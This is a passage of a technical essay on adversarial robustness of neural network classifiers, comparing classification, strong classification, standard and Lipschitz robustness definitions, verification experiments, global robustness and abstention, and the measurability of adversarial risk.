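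Many people assume truth proximity without checking it. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which concerns a network that classifies and locates objects in medical scans, states that bounding the size of a perturbation ensures that the content of the image does not change. A norm bound alone cannot ensure this, although the radius in that paper may well be small enough. Small objects are a difficult case because a small L2 perturbation is enough to cover one up.

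For CIFAR-10, the evidence on whether a perturbation can change the true class depends on the radius. Gourdeau regards the classes as generally well separated, since a boat, for example, looks nothing like a dog. Suggala et al. cite experiments with human viewers by Sharif et al. suggesting that L∞ perturbations above 0.1 can change the true class. Suggala et al. consider it an open question whether perturbations at the smaller radii in common use can also do so.

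Recent work also studies the opposite case, large perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to these large ones.

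## How far the output may move

CR and SCR constrain the true class's score, while SR and LR limit how far the scores may move, regardless of which class is true.

*Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the paper that set out the four formulas, ranks these definitions by logical strength. It concludes that LR is stronger than SR and that SCR is stronger than CR, both of which hold under mild conditions. It also concludes that neither pair can be ranked against the other, which is true for fixed parameters but leaves out some useful connections between the pairs.

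L∞ is the simplest norm for measuring how far the output moves. Under L∞, SR with δ = 0.1 means that no score moves by more than 0.1 anywhere in the ball.

### LR implies SR, but SR gives no value for L

The proof that LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL) takes one line. For every x′ in the ε-ball,

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\| \ \le\ L\,\|x'-x\| \ \le\ L\varepsilon$$

The left inequality is LR, and the right one holds because x′ is within ε of x. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the scores can move by at most 0.2.

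The converse is false. If a single score is f(x) = √|x|, then within a radius of 0.01 around the input 0, the score moves by at most √0.01 = 0.1, so SR holds with δ = 0.1. LR would require √|x′| ≤ L|x′| throughout this ball, but the inequality fails whenever 0 < |x′| < 1/L². With L = 10, it holds at the edge of the ball but fails closer to 0. At x′ = 0.0001, for example, the score has moved by 0.01, ten times what LR permits. Raising L to 1,000 confines the failures to within a millionth of 0, but no value of L removes them, because the square root becomes infinitely steep at 0.

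Casadio and colleagues stated the result correctly in 2021: no single L works for every network that satisfies SR(ε, δ). The version they published in 2022 makes a stronger claim, that some models satisfy SR but do not satisfy LR for any L. This is true of the square root but false for the ReLU networks in their own experiments. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a finite network of such neurons is made up of finitely many linear pieces. Each piece has a finite slope, and the steepest one gives a valid L. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a Lipschitz constant, with the exception of networks that contain attention layers, the main component of language models. (Attention has no constant that works for all inputs at once, but it does have one within any bounded ball.)

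For ReLU networks, the correct statement is that ε and δ alone do not determine L. Two neurons are enough to show this:

$$f(x) = \delta\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(kx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(kx-1)\big]$$

This function is 0 for negative inputs, climbs to δ over a distance of 1/k, and stays there. At the input 0, it satisfies SR(ε, δ) for every ε and k. But it satisfies LR only if L is at least δk. With δ = 0.1, the smallest possible L is 10 for k = 100 and 100,000 for k = 1,000,000.

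So LR guarantees more than SR only for perturbations much smaller than ε. In the steepest of these examples, sensor noise of one millionth can shift the score by the full 0.1 that SR permits. Someone who worries only about an attacker who can perturb the input by up to ε may not care, since that attacker can already cause the same shift.

### A threshold on the true class

SCR implies CR if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the true class has a score above 0.5, every other class has a score below 0.5.

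If the threshold η is below 0.5, passing the test does not guarantee that the true class has the highest score. With η = 0.3, a true class at 0.35 passes even if another class has 0.40. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold above 0.5, such as the usual 0.52.

CR does not imply SCR at such thresholds, because CR guarantees only that the true class has at least the average probability, which is 0.1 with ten classes. For example, the true class can have the highest probability at 0.19 while the other nine have 0.09 each.

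SCR also limits how far the scores can move. If the true class's probability stays between η and 1, it can't change by more than 1 − η. Every other class stays between 0 and 1 − η, so the same limit applies. Therefore SCR(ε, η) implies SR(ε, 1 − η) under the L∞ norm. This guarantee is weak at η = 0.52, where scores can move by up to 0.48, but at η = 0.95 they can move by at most 0.05. The two definitions are incomparable only if δ is smaller than 1 − η. For example, if the true class's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the classifier can satisfy SCR at η = 0.52 but violates SR at δ = 0.3.

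### Stable scores can still give the wrong class

Neither SR nor LR implies CR. A network that gives the same wrong answer to every input satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0, the strictest settings, but it never predicts the true class. For this reason, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets the robustness radius to zero wherever the original prediction is wrong.

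Even when a classifier labels an input correctly, SR and LR can allow a perturbation to change the predicted class. If two classes have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, a movement of 0.02 is enough to swap them. SR with δ = 0.1 permits that movement, and so does LR if L is large enough.

CR does not imply SR or LR either, because the true class can keep the highest score while that score varies between 0.51 and 0.99. CR also does not limit how abruptly the score changes.

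A different version of SR, used in Casadio and colleagues' 2021 formulas, does guarantee the class. It compares f(x′) with the label instead of with f(x). The label is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the scores are probabilities, keeping them within δ of this vector is the same as keeping the true class's score at 1 − δ or above. With δ = 0.48, this is the same as SCR at 0.52, except when the score is exactly 0.52.

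With the same substitution, a softmax network cannot satisfy LR. LR permits no movement at x′ = x, so the scores would have to equal the label exactly, but a softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing the output with f(x), because a robustness penalty that uses the label also penalizes a network that is stable but wrong. The penalty's weight then no longer controls the balance between accuracy and robustness.

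### How a margin turns SR into CR

SR does guarantee the class at inputs where the classifier is right by a large enough margin. Suppose y is the true class and has the highest score at x, and no score moves by more than δ. In the worst case, y's score falls by δ while a competitor's rises by δ. For any other class j,

$$f_y(x') - f_j(x') \ \ge\ \big(f_y(x)-\delta\big) - \big(f_j(x)+\delta\big) \ \ge\ \text{margin}(x) - 2\delta$$

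If the margin exceeds 2δ, the right side is positive and y stays ahead throughout the ball. So SR(ε, δ) then implies CR(ε).

A correct prediction with scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a margin of 0.50. With δ = 0.2, the top score can fall to 0.50 and the second can rise to 0.40, so the predicted class can't change. With δ = 0.3, they can reach 0.40 and 0.50, so the class may change. For scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the margin is 0.02, so δ would have to be below 0.01 to guarantee the class. A margin between probabilities is never more than 1, so this argument can't show that SR preserves the class when δ is 0.5 or more.

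LR gives a radius instead of a yes or no. The scores move by at most Lr within distance r of x, so the class is safe as long as 2Lr is less than the margin. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the resulting radii for the two most common norms:

$$r_\infty = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{2L}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

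L must be measured in the matching norm. The factor is smaller for L2 because changing two scores by δ each, in opposite directions, gives a change of Euclidean length √2 δ. If LR holds only inside an ε-ball, the guarantee covers only perturbations of size up to ε.

These radii are exact for the four-pixel classifier, whose scores of 1.2 and 0.9 give a margin of 0.3. Under L∞, L is 2 and the radius is 0.075. Lowering the first two pixels and raising the other two by 0.075 each ties the scores at 1.05. Under L2, L is √2 and the radius is 0.15. A radius of 0.1 was therefore enough to flip the prediction under L∞ but not under L2.

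For deep networks, the calculated radius is usually much smaller than the true one, because the known L is often far too large. The layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet is roughly 790,000, so a margin of 10 would guarantee the class only within an L2 distance of about 0.000009.

Brau and colleagues describe networks that avoid this problem by keeping the Lipschitz constant of every layer, and so of the whole network, at 1 or below. The training loss then penalises any margin below √2 Lε, the margin needed to guarantee that the class stays the same within radius ε. They warn that a large margin is not evidence of robustness if L is unknown, since an ordinary network's margin may be much larger but fall to zero over a much shorter distance.

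The conversions between the definitions, for probabilities and the L∞ norm, are:

| If this holds at x | then so does this | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | SR(ε, εL) | always |
| SCR(ε, η) | CR(ε) | η is at least 0.5 |
| SCR(ε, η) | SR(ε, 1 − η) | always |
| SR(ε, δ) | CR(ε) | x is correctly classified with a margin above 2δ |
| SR(ε, δ) | SCR(ε, η) | the true class has a score above η + δ at x |
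| LR(ε, L) | CR(r), for r up to ε | x is correctly classified with a margin above 2Lr |

All of these concern one fixed network. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that adding neurons to the network can also turn an SR question into a CR question. This matters for verifiers but does not make the definitions equivalent.

### Which verdict is right for an uncertain input

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the disagreement between SR and CR with two hypothetical handwritten sevens. The network gives one a probability of 85% of being a 7 and the other only 51%. For each image, they consider two perturbations. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.52, the definitions judge them as follows:

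| Probability of 7 | New class | SR | CR | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | 7 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 85% → 45% | 9 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| 51% → 91% | 7 | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| 51% → 49% | 9 | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

SCR fails for both perturbations of the uncertain image because the true class's probability is below the threshold before any perturbation. No classifier can satisfy SCR at an input where it gives the true class a probability of 52% or less.

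Casadio and colleagues favor SR. They consider the jump from 51% to 91% a mistake that CR allows, and the change from 51% to 49% a harmless one that CR forbids.

Their further claim that SR and CR agree on images with high confidence is only half true. When a prediction is confident and correct, SR with a small δ implies CR by the margin argument, but CR doesn't imply SR. If the first image's top probability falls from 85% to 60%, the class stays the same and CR holds, but the score has moved by 0.25.

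Which verdict is better depends on how the output is used. A machine that sorts letters by postcode uses only the class. A change from 51% to 49% sends the letter to the wrong place, while a jump to 91% has no effect, so CR gives the right verdict in both cases.

Now suppose a medical system refers every case with a confidence below 90% to a doctor. A jump from 51% to 91% removes the case from review, while a drop from 51% to 49% does not. SR limits the size of such a jump, but CR allows it because the predicted class stays the same. SR is also the better choice when another program combines the probabilities with other evidence, because the result then depends on their values and not just on which is largest.

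However, SR does not account for whether a change in confidence is justified. If a perturbation darkens the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 9, higher confidence would be appropriate, but the increase still violates SR.

### An experiment with 30 hidden neurons

In a 2022 paper, Casadio and colleagues tested whether logical strength matters in practice. They trained networks for different definitions of robustness and checked them with Marabou, a complete verifier. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST and a selection of German traffic signs in ten classes, cropped to greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels. The networks they checked were very small, with one hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons, and they ran Marabou on 200 test images.

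The researchers trained some networks normally and the others with a loss that also penalized violations of SCR, SR or LR. To find violations, they used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. The ball had an L∞ radius of 0.1, and the other parameters were δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52.

Training for standard robustness (SR) raised the share of Fashion-MNIST images that the verifier Marabou could prove met SR from at most 1.5% to 65.8%. Training for Lipschitz robustness (LR) raised that share to 100%, and the share reached 97% on the traffic signs. But Marabou could not prove LR for any image on any network, including the networks trained for LR.

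Training for SCR also increased the share of images that satisfied CR, but the effect was about ten times smaller than that of LR training on SR. LR training improved CR more than SCR training did. (The figure of 65.8% can't be a share of exactly 200 images, as that would be 131.6 images, so it must rest on a different count.)

Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for the stronger property, LR, to prove the weaker one, SR. Their results support LR training with these settings, but the settings also made LR much stricter, so the results do not show that the form of LR caused the improvement.

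With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, LR lets the scores move by at most 1 at the edge of the ball, while SR with δ = 10 lets them move by 10. If an attack at the edge of the ball moves the scores by 5, the SR penalty is zero, so it does not reduce the movement any further during training. The LR penalty is still positive and continues to reduce the movement towards 1. An LR-trained network therefore has a good chance of ending up well below the limit of 10 that the verifier checks for SR.

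A fairer comparison would use SR training with δ = 1, or LR training with L = 100, so that both definitions permit the same movement at the edge. If LR training still did better, one could credit its tighter limits close to x.

The same mismatch affects the failure to prove LR. The verifier used the training values, so the LR query was ten times stricter than the SR query at the edge of the ball and a hundred times stricter at a distance of 0.01. If the scores at the edge moved by 3 around every image, for instance, the proof rate would be 100% for SR and 0% for LR. LR with L = 10 could not be proved for these networks, but a larger L might have been provable.

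Casadio and colleagues also attacked larger networks, with 100 hidden neurons. LR training protected better than SR training against attacks on either property, and every network was weakest against attacks on LR. They take this as confirmation that stronger properties are harder to achieve, but the difference in limits would make LR attacks easier even if the distance to the original image played no role. Even at the edge of the allowed perturbations, an attack on LR succeeds when a score moves by more than 1, while an attack on SR succeeds only when it moves by more than 10.

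The SCR results have a different problem because the networks clamped each score to between −100 and 100 instead of ending in a softmax, which Marabou could not handle. On this scale, the true class can satisfy SCR's threshold of 0.52 with a score of 1 while the network predicts another class with a score of 60. SCR therefore need not imply CR in these networks, so the small effect of SCR training on CR is weak evidence of how the two definitions relate when the scores are probabilities.

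The margin argument may explain why LR training helped CR. If each score can move by at most 10, a correct prediction needs a margin above 20 to be safe, but a margin above 2 is enough if the limit is 1. Smaller movements would therefore make CR easier to satisfy, as long as training did not shrink the margins just as much. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because Marabou never proved the tighter limit.

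LR training had little effect on accuracy in the larger networks. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6%, and on traffic signs it rose slightly from 92.4% to 93.1%. Standard adversarial training protected best against attacks on SR and SCR, but its accuracy was lower, at 85.1% and 83.5%.

### What δ, η and L mean to someone choosing them

Casadio and colleagues rate CR as the easiest definition to interpret because its only parameter is the radius. They put SR and SCR in the middle and LR last.

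The values of δ and η are easy to interpret only if the scores are probabilities. A δ of 0.1 then means ten percentage points, and an η of 0.52 means a narrow majority. If the scores range from −100 to 100, an η of 0.52 doesn't indicate a majority, and a δ of 10 is a twentieth of the full range. For probabilities, a δ of 10 would rule nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1.

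Raw scores can also move without affecting the prediction. If a permitted change to the input adds 20 to every score, the predicted class and the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the classifier violates SR with δ = 10. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 2 also leaves the class unchanged, but doubles both how far the scores move and the smallest valid L. A low δ or L therefore means little by itself, because shrinking the scores lowers both.

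L also depends on the scale of the inputs. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, an L of 10 becomes about 0.04 for the same network. For a classifier, the radius margin/(2L) is easier to interpret than L and more useful to report, because it is a distance between inputs, in the same units as ε, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

A network that outputs a quantity instead of a class has no margin, and CR and SCR do not apply to it. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied such a network, which steers a simulated glider by shifting its centre of mass. They trained the network for LR by searching around each training point for the perturbation that gave the highest value of L and adding that value to the loss.

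They could not verify LR, because their query could not include the distance between the two inputs. They replaced it with a fixed limit on the movement of the output:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x')-f(x)\| \le L^*/\varepsilon$$

Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that this is SR with δ = L\*/ε and describe it as less strict than LR. LR with constant L\* permits a movement of at most εL\*, so the limit they checked is 1/ε² times as large. In one test of the network trained for robustness, with ε = 0.01 and L\* = 0.001, the property held at 92.5% of the training points. The permitted movement was 0.1, whereas LR would have permitted 0.00001. At the edge of the ball, a movement of 0.1 corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 10 rather than 0.001.

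Dividing by ε also reverses the effect of the radius. A larger ball allows the output to move further under LR, but less far under the replacement. This makes it hard to compare results across radii, and L\* can no longer be read as a limit on the slope. The limit εL\* would have avoided both problems. It is the tightest limit on the output's movement that LR implies, and because it is a fixed number, the query would not have needed the distance between inputs.

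## Whether the guarantee covers test points, the data distribution or every input

CR, SCR, SR and LR each concern a single input x and the ball around it, but people use classifiers on inputs that nobody has tested. A robustness result has one of four scopes, and the scope determines what the result implies about a new input.

- One input. A proof of CR at x covers the ball around x. A new input at distance d from x gets the same class if d is at most ε, and the proof covers the new input's own neighbourhood only out to radius ε − d. It implies nothing about inputs further away.
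- A finite test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines the robustness of a network over a dataset as the share of its inputs that a verifier can certify. This share describes only those inputs, unless they are a random sample of something larger.
- The average over a distribution. Adversarial risk is the probability that a new input from the data distribution is vulnerable. It does not identify which inputs are.
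- Every input. Global robustness covers any new input, including one that an attacker invents.

People usually measure the second but want something closer to the third or fourth. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that network designers care about all "relevant" balls but use the ones around a test set, because nobody has a formal description of which balls are relevant. The shape of the data manifold, the region of the input space where real data lie, is also usually unknown, so Casadio and colleagues approximate the manifold by the balls around the training inputs.

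### What 200 test images can establish

If the test inputs are a random sample, the share that passes is an estimate of the share of new inputs that would pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error of such an estimate. If p is the true share and p̂ is the share among n independently drawn inputs, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,\big] \ \le\ 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

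Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the error at 95% confidence:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

The error t is 9.6 percentage points for 200 inputs, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many inputs.

Casadio and colleagues tested their networks on 200 Fashion-MNIST images. The verifier proved CR for 34% of them when the network was trained for LR, so the share among new images could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. Training for SCR raised the share with proven CR from 1.5% to 2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.5% to 1% on traffic signs. Each gain is a single image, which could easily be chance.

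Hoeffding's inequality is loose when nearly all inputs pass. If 200 out of 200 pass, it gives a lower bound of 90.4% on the true share of inputs that pass. A direct calculation raises the bound to 98.5% with 95% confidence, because if the true share were 98.5%, the chance of 200 passes in a row would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

These figures assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that nobody used the test inputs to train or select the classifier. They also do not account for verifier errors. *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that an incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust inputs. The measured share of robust inputs is then too low on average, and testing more inputs does not correct this.

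### How the distribution determines the risk

The one-dimensional classifier from earlier, with its boundary at 0.52 and the true boundary at 0.50, had a risk between 0.12 and 0.22 at radius 0.1, depending on the definition, when the inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If no inputs occur between 0.35 and 0.65, the same classifier has zero risk under every definition, because all the vulnerable inputs lay between 0.40 and 0.62.

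If all inputs lie between 0.42 and 0.62 instead, the prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region risks are all 1, and the risk under the strong definition is 0.6.

A correctly run test can therefore mislead if the classifier is later used on inputs distributed differently from the test data. With the gap in the data, every test input passes, and 200 passes would justify 95% confidence that at least 98.5% of inputs from that distribution would pass. If the classifier is then used on evenly spread inputs, a fifth of them are vulnerable under the prediction-change definition.

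### Why an error of 1% can become 50% on random bits

Diochnos and colleagues proved that when inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, whatever the true rule, no classifier that makes even occasional errors can be robust against more than a small share of changed bits. The adversary flips bits to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an adversary who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%, and one who may flip about 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 and 234 bits.

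The constants 1.17 and 2.34 are limits for large n. For every n, 1.52√n and 3.04√n flips are enough.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small a set's boundary can be for its size. In the plane, a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. For bit strings, the counterpart of the circle is a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within some number of flips of a centre. A theorem from the 1960s shows that, of all sets of the same size, Hamming balls grow least when every string within r flips is added. A classifier is therefore hardest to attack when its error region is a Hamming ball.

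The ball around the string of all zeros contains the strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random n-bit string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n it is approximately normal. For n = 10,000, the mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so if the error region is a ball that holds 1% of all strings, it contains those with at most about 4,884 ones. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an adversary can move any of these into the error region by changing at most about 117 ones to zeros. For any other error region of the same size, at least as many strings are within that distance.

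In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about

$$r \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2}\,\sqrt{n}$$

flips, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. With an error of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the adversary needs about 238 flips instead of 117 to reach 50%. Only a classifier with no errors at all escapes, since it has no error region to expand.

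Diochnos and colleagues point out that their result does not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. The argument depends on the data being spread over the whole space, so that almost every point is near any set with 1% of the probability. Suppose instead that the data are 100 fixed, equally likely strings of 10,000 bits, and that any two differ in about 5,000 places. A classifier that is wrong only on one of these strings has an error of 1%. Flipping 117 bits of any other string does not turn it into the misclassified one, so the risk stays at 1%.

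Images presumably lie somewhere between these cases. Diochnos and colleagues mention that the result might carry over to images if a smooth function could turn random vectors with a uniform or normal distribution into natural images. A small change to the vector would then produce a small change to the image, so attacks on the vectors could become attacks on the images.

### Global classification robustness forces a constant classifier

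One could avoid the dependence on a distribution by requiring robustness at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write this requirement for CR as

$$\forall x, x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ h(x') = h(x)$$

where h(x) is again the predicted class. No useful classifier satisfies it if the inputs form a connected space, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. To see why, take any two inputs a and b and walk from a to b in a straight line, in steps no longer than ε. Each step ends inside the ball around the point where it began, so the predicted class cannot change. Therefore h(a) = h(b), and since a and b were arbitrary, the classifier is constant.

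If pixel values range from 0 to 1, ten steps with an L∞ radius of 0.1 are enough to turn any image into any other. The argument also works for 8-bit images if ε is at least one brightness level.

If every input in a cube has a positive robustness radius, the classifier must assign the whole cube to one class, even if the radius varies from input to input. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a classifier on a cube of inputs is continuous only if it is constant. A classifier is continuous exactly when each input has a ball around it on which the class is constant. Two or more classes would divide the cube into separate open sets, which is impossible because the cube is connected. Points on the decision boundary therefore never have a positive radius.

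Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. They are right about certificates that are supposed to hold at every input, and right that proofs at selected points do not establish robustness everywhere. But a certificate computed for a new input when it arrives is still useful to the person relying on the prediction, and the impossibility result only means that some inputs will not get one.

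The result also depends on which inputs are possible. Izza and Marques-Silva consider a definition of robustness in which both the original and the perturbed input must satisfy given constraints. If inputs between 0.35 and 0.65 are impossible in the one-dimensional example, the classifier with its boundary at 0.52 is robust under this definition at any radius below 0.3, because crossing the gap takes a step of at least 0.3. If the adversary can produce inputs inside the gap, the classifier is robust only up to a radius of 0.13.

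### What global SR and LR permit

A classifier can satisfy SR and LR globally without being constant, because both allow the scores to change a little at each step. The four-pixel classifier satisfies SR globally with δ = 0.2 at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and LR globally with L = 2, but still predicts A for some images and B for others. Izza and Marques-Silva object that global SR and LR, like the local versions, keep the scores stable without guaranteeing that the class stays the same.

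Global LR does not depend on the radius ε. If we divide the line between any two inputs into steps shorter than ε, the scores change by at most L times the length of each step, and so by at most L times the whole distance. Global LR is therefore the same as ordinary Lipschitz continuity, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes.

SR is restrictive when δ is small and the property must hold for every input. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, any two images are at most ten steps of that size apart, so the score for any class can differ by at most 10δ between them. If δ is 0.05 and the network gives one image a 95% probability of being a cat, it must give every image, including photographs of trucks, at least a 45% probability of being a cat. Casadio and colleagues call SR and LR globally desirable and see no problem with a network also being robust in regions without real data. That is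 reasonable when δ and L are large enough, but requiring SR or LR everywhere with small values limits how confidently the network can distinguish real images.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) restricts global robustness to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input dimension. The box covers every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 but excludes meaningless inputs, such as images with negative brightness. The walk stays inside the box, so the arguments above still apply.

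### Ties between two classes

Global CR becomes possible if the classifier may leave two classes tied. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* gives an example with one input and two scores:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -1 \\ x+1 & -1 \le x \le -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ x & \tfrac12 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & x \ge 1 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - f_1(x)$$

(The fourth line in the paper has x − 1, but this would make the score jump from ½ to −½, so x must be intended.) Class 2 has the higher score below −½, class 1 has the higher score above ½, and the two are tied in between. If either class counts as the prediction in a tie, every ball of radius ½ has a class that counts as the prediction at every point in it.

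The paper gives the radius as 1, which does not fit its definition. The ball of radius 1 around 0 contains both −0.9, where only class 2 is highest, and 0.9, where only class 1 is highest. A radius of 1 would be right for a definition that compares pairs of inputs, since any two inputs at most 1 apart share a possible class.

The paper describes such functions as artificial and unlikely to result from training. They are also of little practical use, because a user who needs one answer has to break the ties by some rule, and that rule creates a boundary where the walk changes class.

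### A label for "no answer"

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a better definition, which lets the network decline to classify an input by labelling it ⊥. Global robustness then requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same label, unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The network can therefore assign different classes if a strip of abstentions separates their regions.

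Their network decides when to abstain by applying the margin argument at a radius r, with a separate upper bound Kᵢ on how fast the score of each class i can change. If j is the class with the highest score, the network gives ⊥ the score

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\ \big[f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,r\big]$$

and answers j only if fⱼ(x) is higher. Whenever it answers, the original network is locally robust at x with radius r.

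Setting r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart got different answers. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so it would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible. This is the same factor of two as in the example with ties.

The four-pixel image had a margin of 0.3, and each score changes by at most twice the L∞ distance. With r = 0.05, the required margin is 0.2, so the network answers A. With r = 0.1, the required margin is 0.4, so the network abstains.

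This guarantee stops an attacker from switching the answer to another class, but not from making the classifier abstain. If the one-dimensional classifier abstains whenever it is not locally robust at radius 0.05, it answers 0 below 0.47, 1 from 0.57 upwards and ⊥ (abstains) in between. An attacker who moves an input from 0.60 to 0.55 therefore changes the answer from 1 to ⊥, not to 0. Someone who needs an answer for every input may consider that a successful attack.

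The guarantee also doesn't require the answers to be right, and a network that always abstains satisfies it. Leino and colleagues therefore report the share of test inputs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly, which was 63% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58. The guarantee against conflicting answers holds for every input, but how often the network gives a useful answer depends on the data. The one-dimensional classifier abstains on 10% of inputs if they are evenly spread, and on none if there is no data between 0.35 and 0.65.

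Leino and colleagues prove that a network with a global Lipschitz bound can certify as many test inputs as one whose bound only has to hold near those inputs. If a classifier is robust at each point of a finite set with radius ε, any two of those points in different classes are more than 2ε apart. A network can therefore place its boundary halfway between the classes and let its score grow in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The score then has the same slope everywhere, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary. They caution that training may not find such a network.

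*Beyond Robustness* (2021) observes that any classifier becomes globally robust if it abstains (returns ⊥) wherever it is unstable, but that the definition does not help check an existing classifier that was never trained to abstain. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a different kind of attack and proves that robust classification is hard without abstention, but that classifiers that can abstain are robust.

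A confidence threshold has a similar effect. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires a stable class only at inputs where the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and describes a search for the lowest threshold at which this requirement holds. It also defines a targeted version that permits some mistakes. For example, a perturbed image of a dog may be classified as a cat but not as a truck. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) likewise requires robustness for all inputs with sufficiently confident outputs. On the walk from one class to another, the confidence must drop below the threshold before the class changes, so the low-confidence inputs serve the same purpose as ⊥.

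The term "global robustness" can therefore refer to different guarantees. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of the term.

### Why CR assumes a distance between classes

Even on a finite test set, CR can be impossible to satisfy. If an input at 0.45 has class 0 and one at 0.55 has class 1, their balls of radius 0.1 overlap, and a classifier would have to assign both classes to 0.50 to satisfy the true-class version of CR at both inputs. In general, CR can hold at two inputs with different labels only if they are more than 2ε apart.

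Casadio and colleagues describe this as an assumption about the dataset. Requiring a constant class makes sense only where no decision boundary passes through the ball, so anyone who trains for CR or SCR implicitly assumes that the data lie away from the boundaries. They think the assumption usually holds because most datasets give each input a single label rather than class probabilities. But a single label doesn't show that an input is far from a boundary, since annotators may have had to pick one for an ambiguous image. The distance between differently labelled inputs is better evidence, but a sample gives only an upper limit on the radius, because new data may lie closer together.

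SR and LR don't need that assumption, because at an ambiguous input the scores can be nearly equal and change gradually from one side to the other.

### When adversarial risk is well defined

Adversarial risk is the probability of the set of vulnerable inputs. This probability is defined only if the set is measurable, and not every set is. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) examines whether the set of vulnerable inputs is always measurable.

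They consider two classes and the corrupted-instance definition. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts class 1. An input of class 0 is vulnerable if it lies within ε of some point of A. These inputs form the expansion of A, written A^⊕ε, which is the union of all balls of radius ε around points of A. If q₀ and q₁ are the shares of the two classes and p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of their inputs, then

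$$\mathrm{Risk}_\varepsilon = q_0\, p_0\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big) + q_1\, p_1\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)$$

where Aᶜ is the region where the classifier predicts class 0.

The standard family of measurable sets is the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countably many basic operations. Pydi and Jog show that for every radius, some Borel set has an expansion that is not Borel, so its risk is undefined. Their first remedy is to extend the probabilities to a larger family of sets that contains the expansion of every Borel set. Their second applies to ordinary Euclidean space, where A only needs to be Lebesgue measurable, which roughly means that it has a well-defined volume. The expansion then contains all points closer to A than ε and none farther away than ε. The points at distance exactly ε have volume zero, so including or excluding them does not affect whether the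 expansion is measurable.

This matters for theorems about all possible classifiers, but not for a ReLU network, whose decision regions consist of finitely many pieces with flat sides. Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

Some researchers replace the expansion with the set of all points at distance ε or less from A, which is always measurable. The two definitions can differ if a single input has positive probability. Suppose an input of class 0 lies at 0, the classifier predicts 1 only above 0.1, and ε is 0.1. The adversary can move the input to 0.1 but no further, so the input is safe. But its distance from A is exactly 0.1, so the alternative definition counts it as vulnerable. If the inputs have a probability density, such cases have probability zero and the definitions agree.

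### Moving a whole distribution

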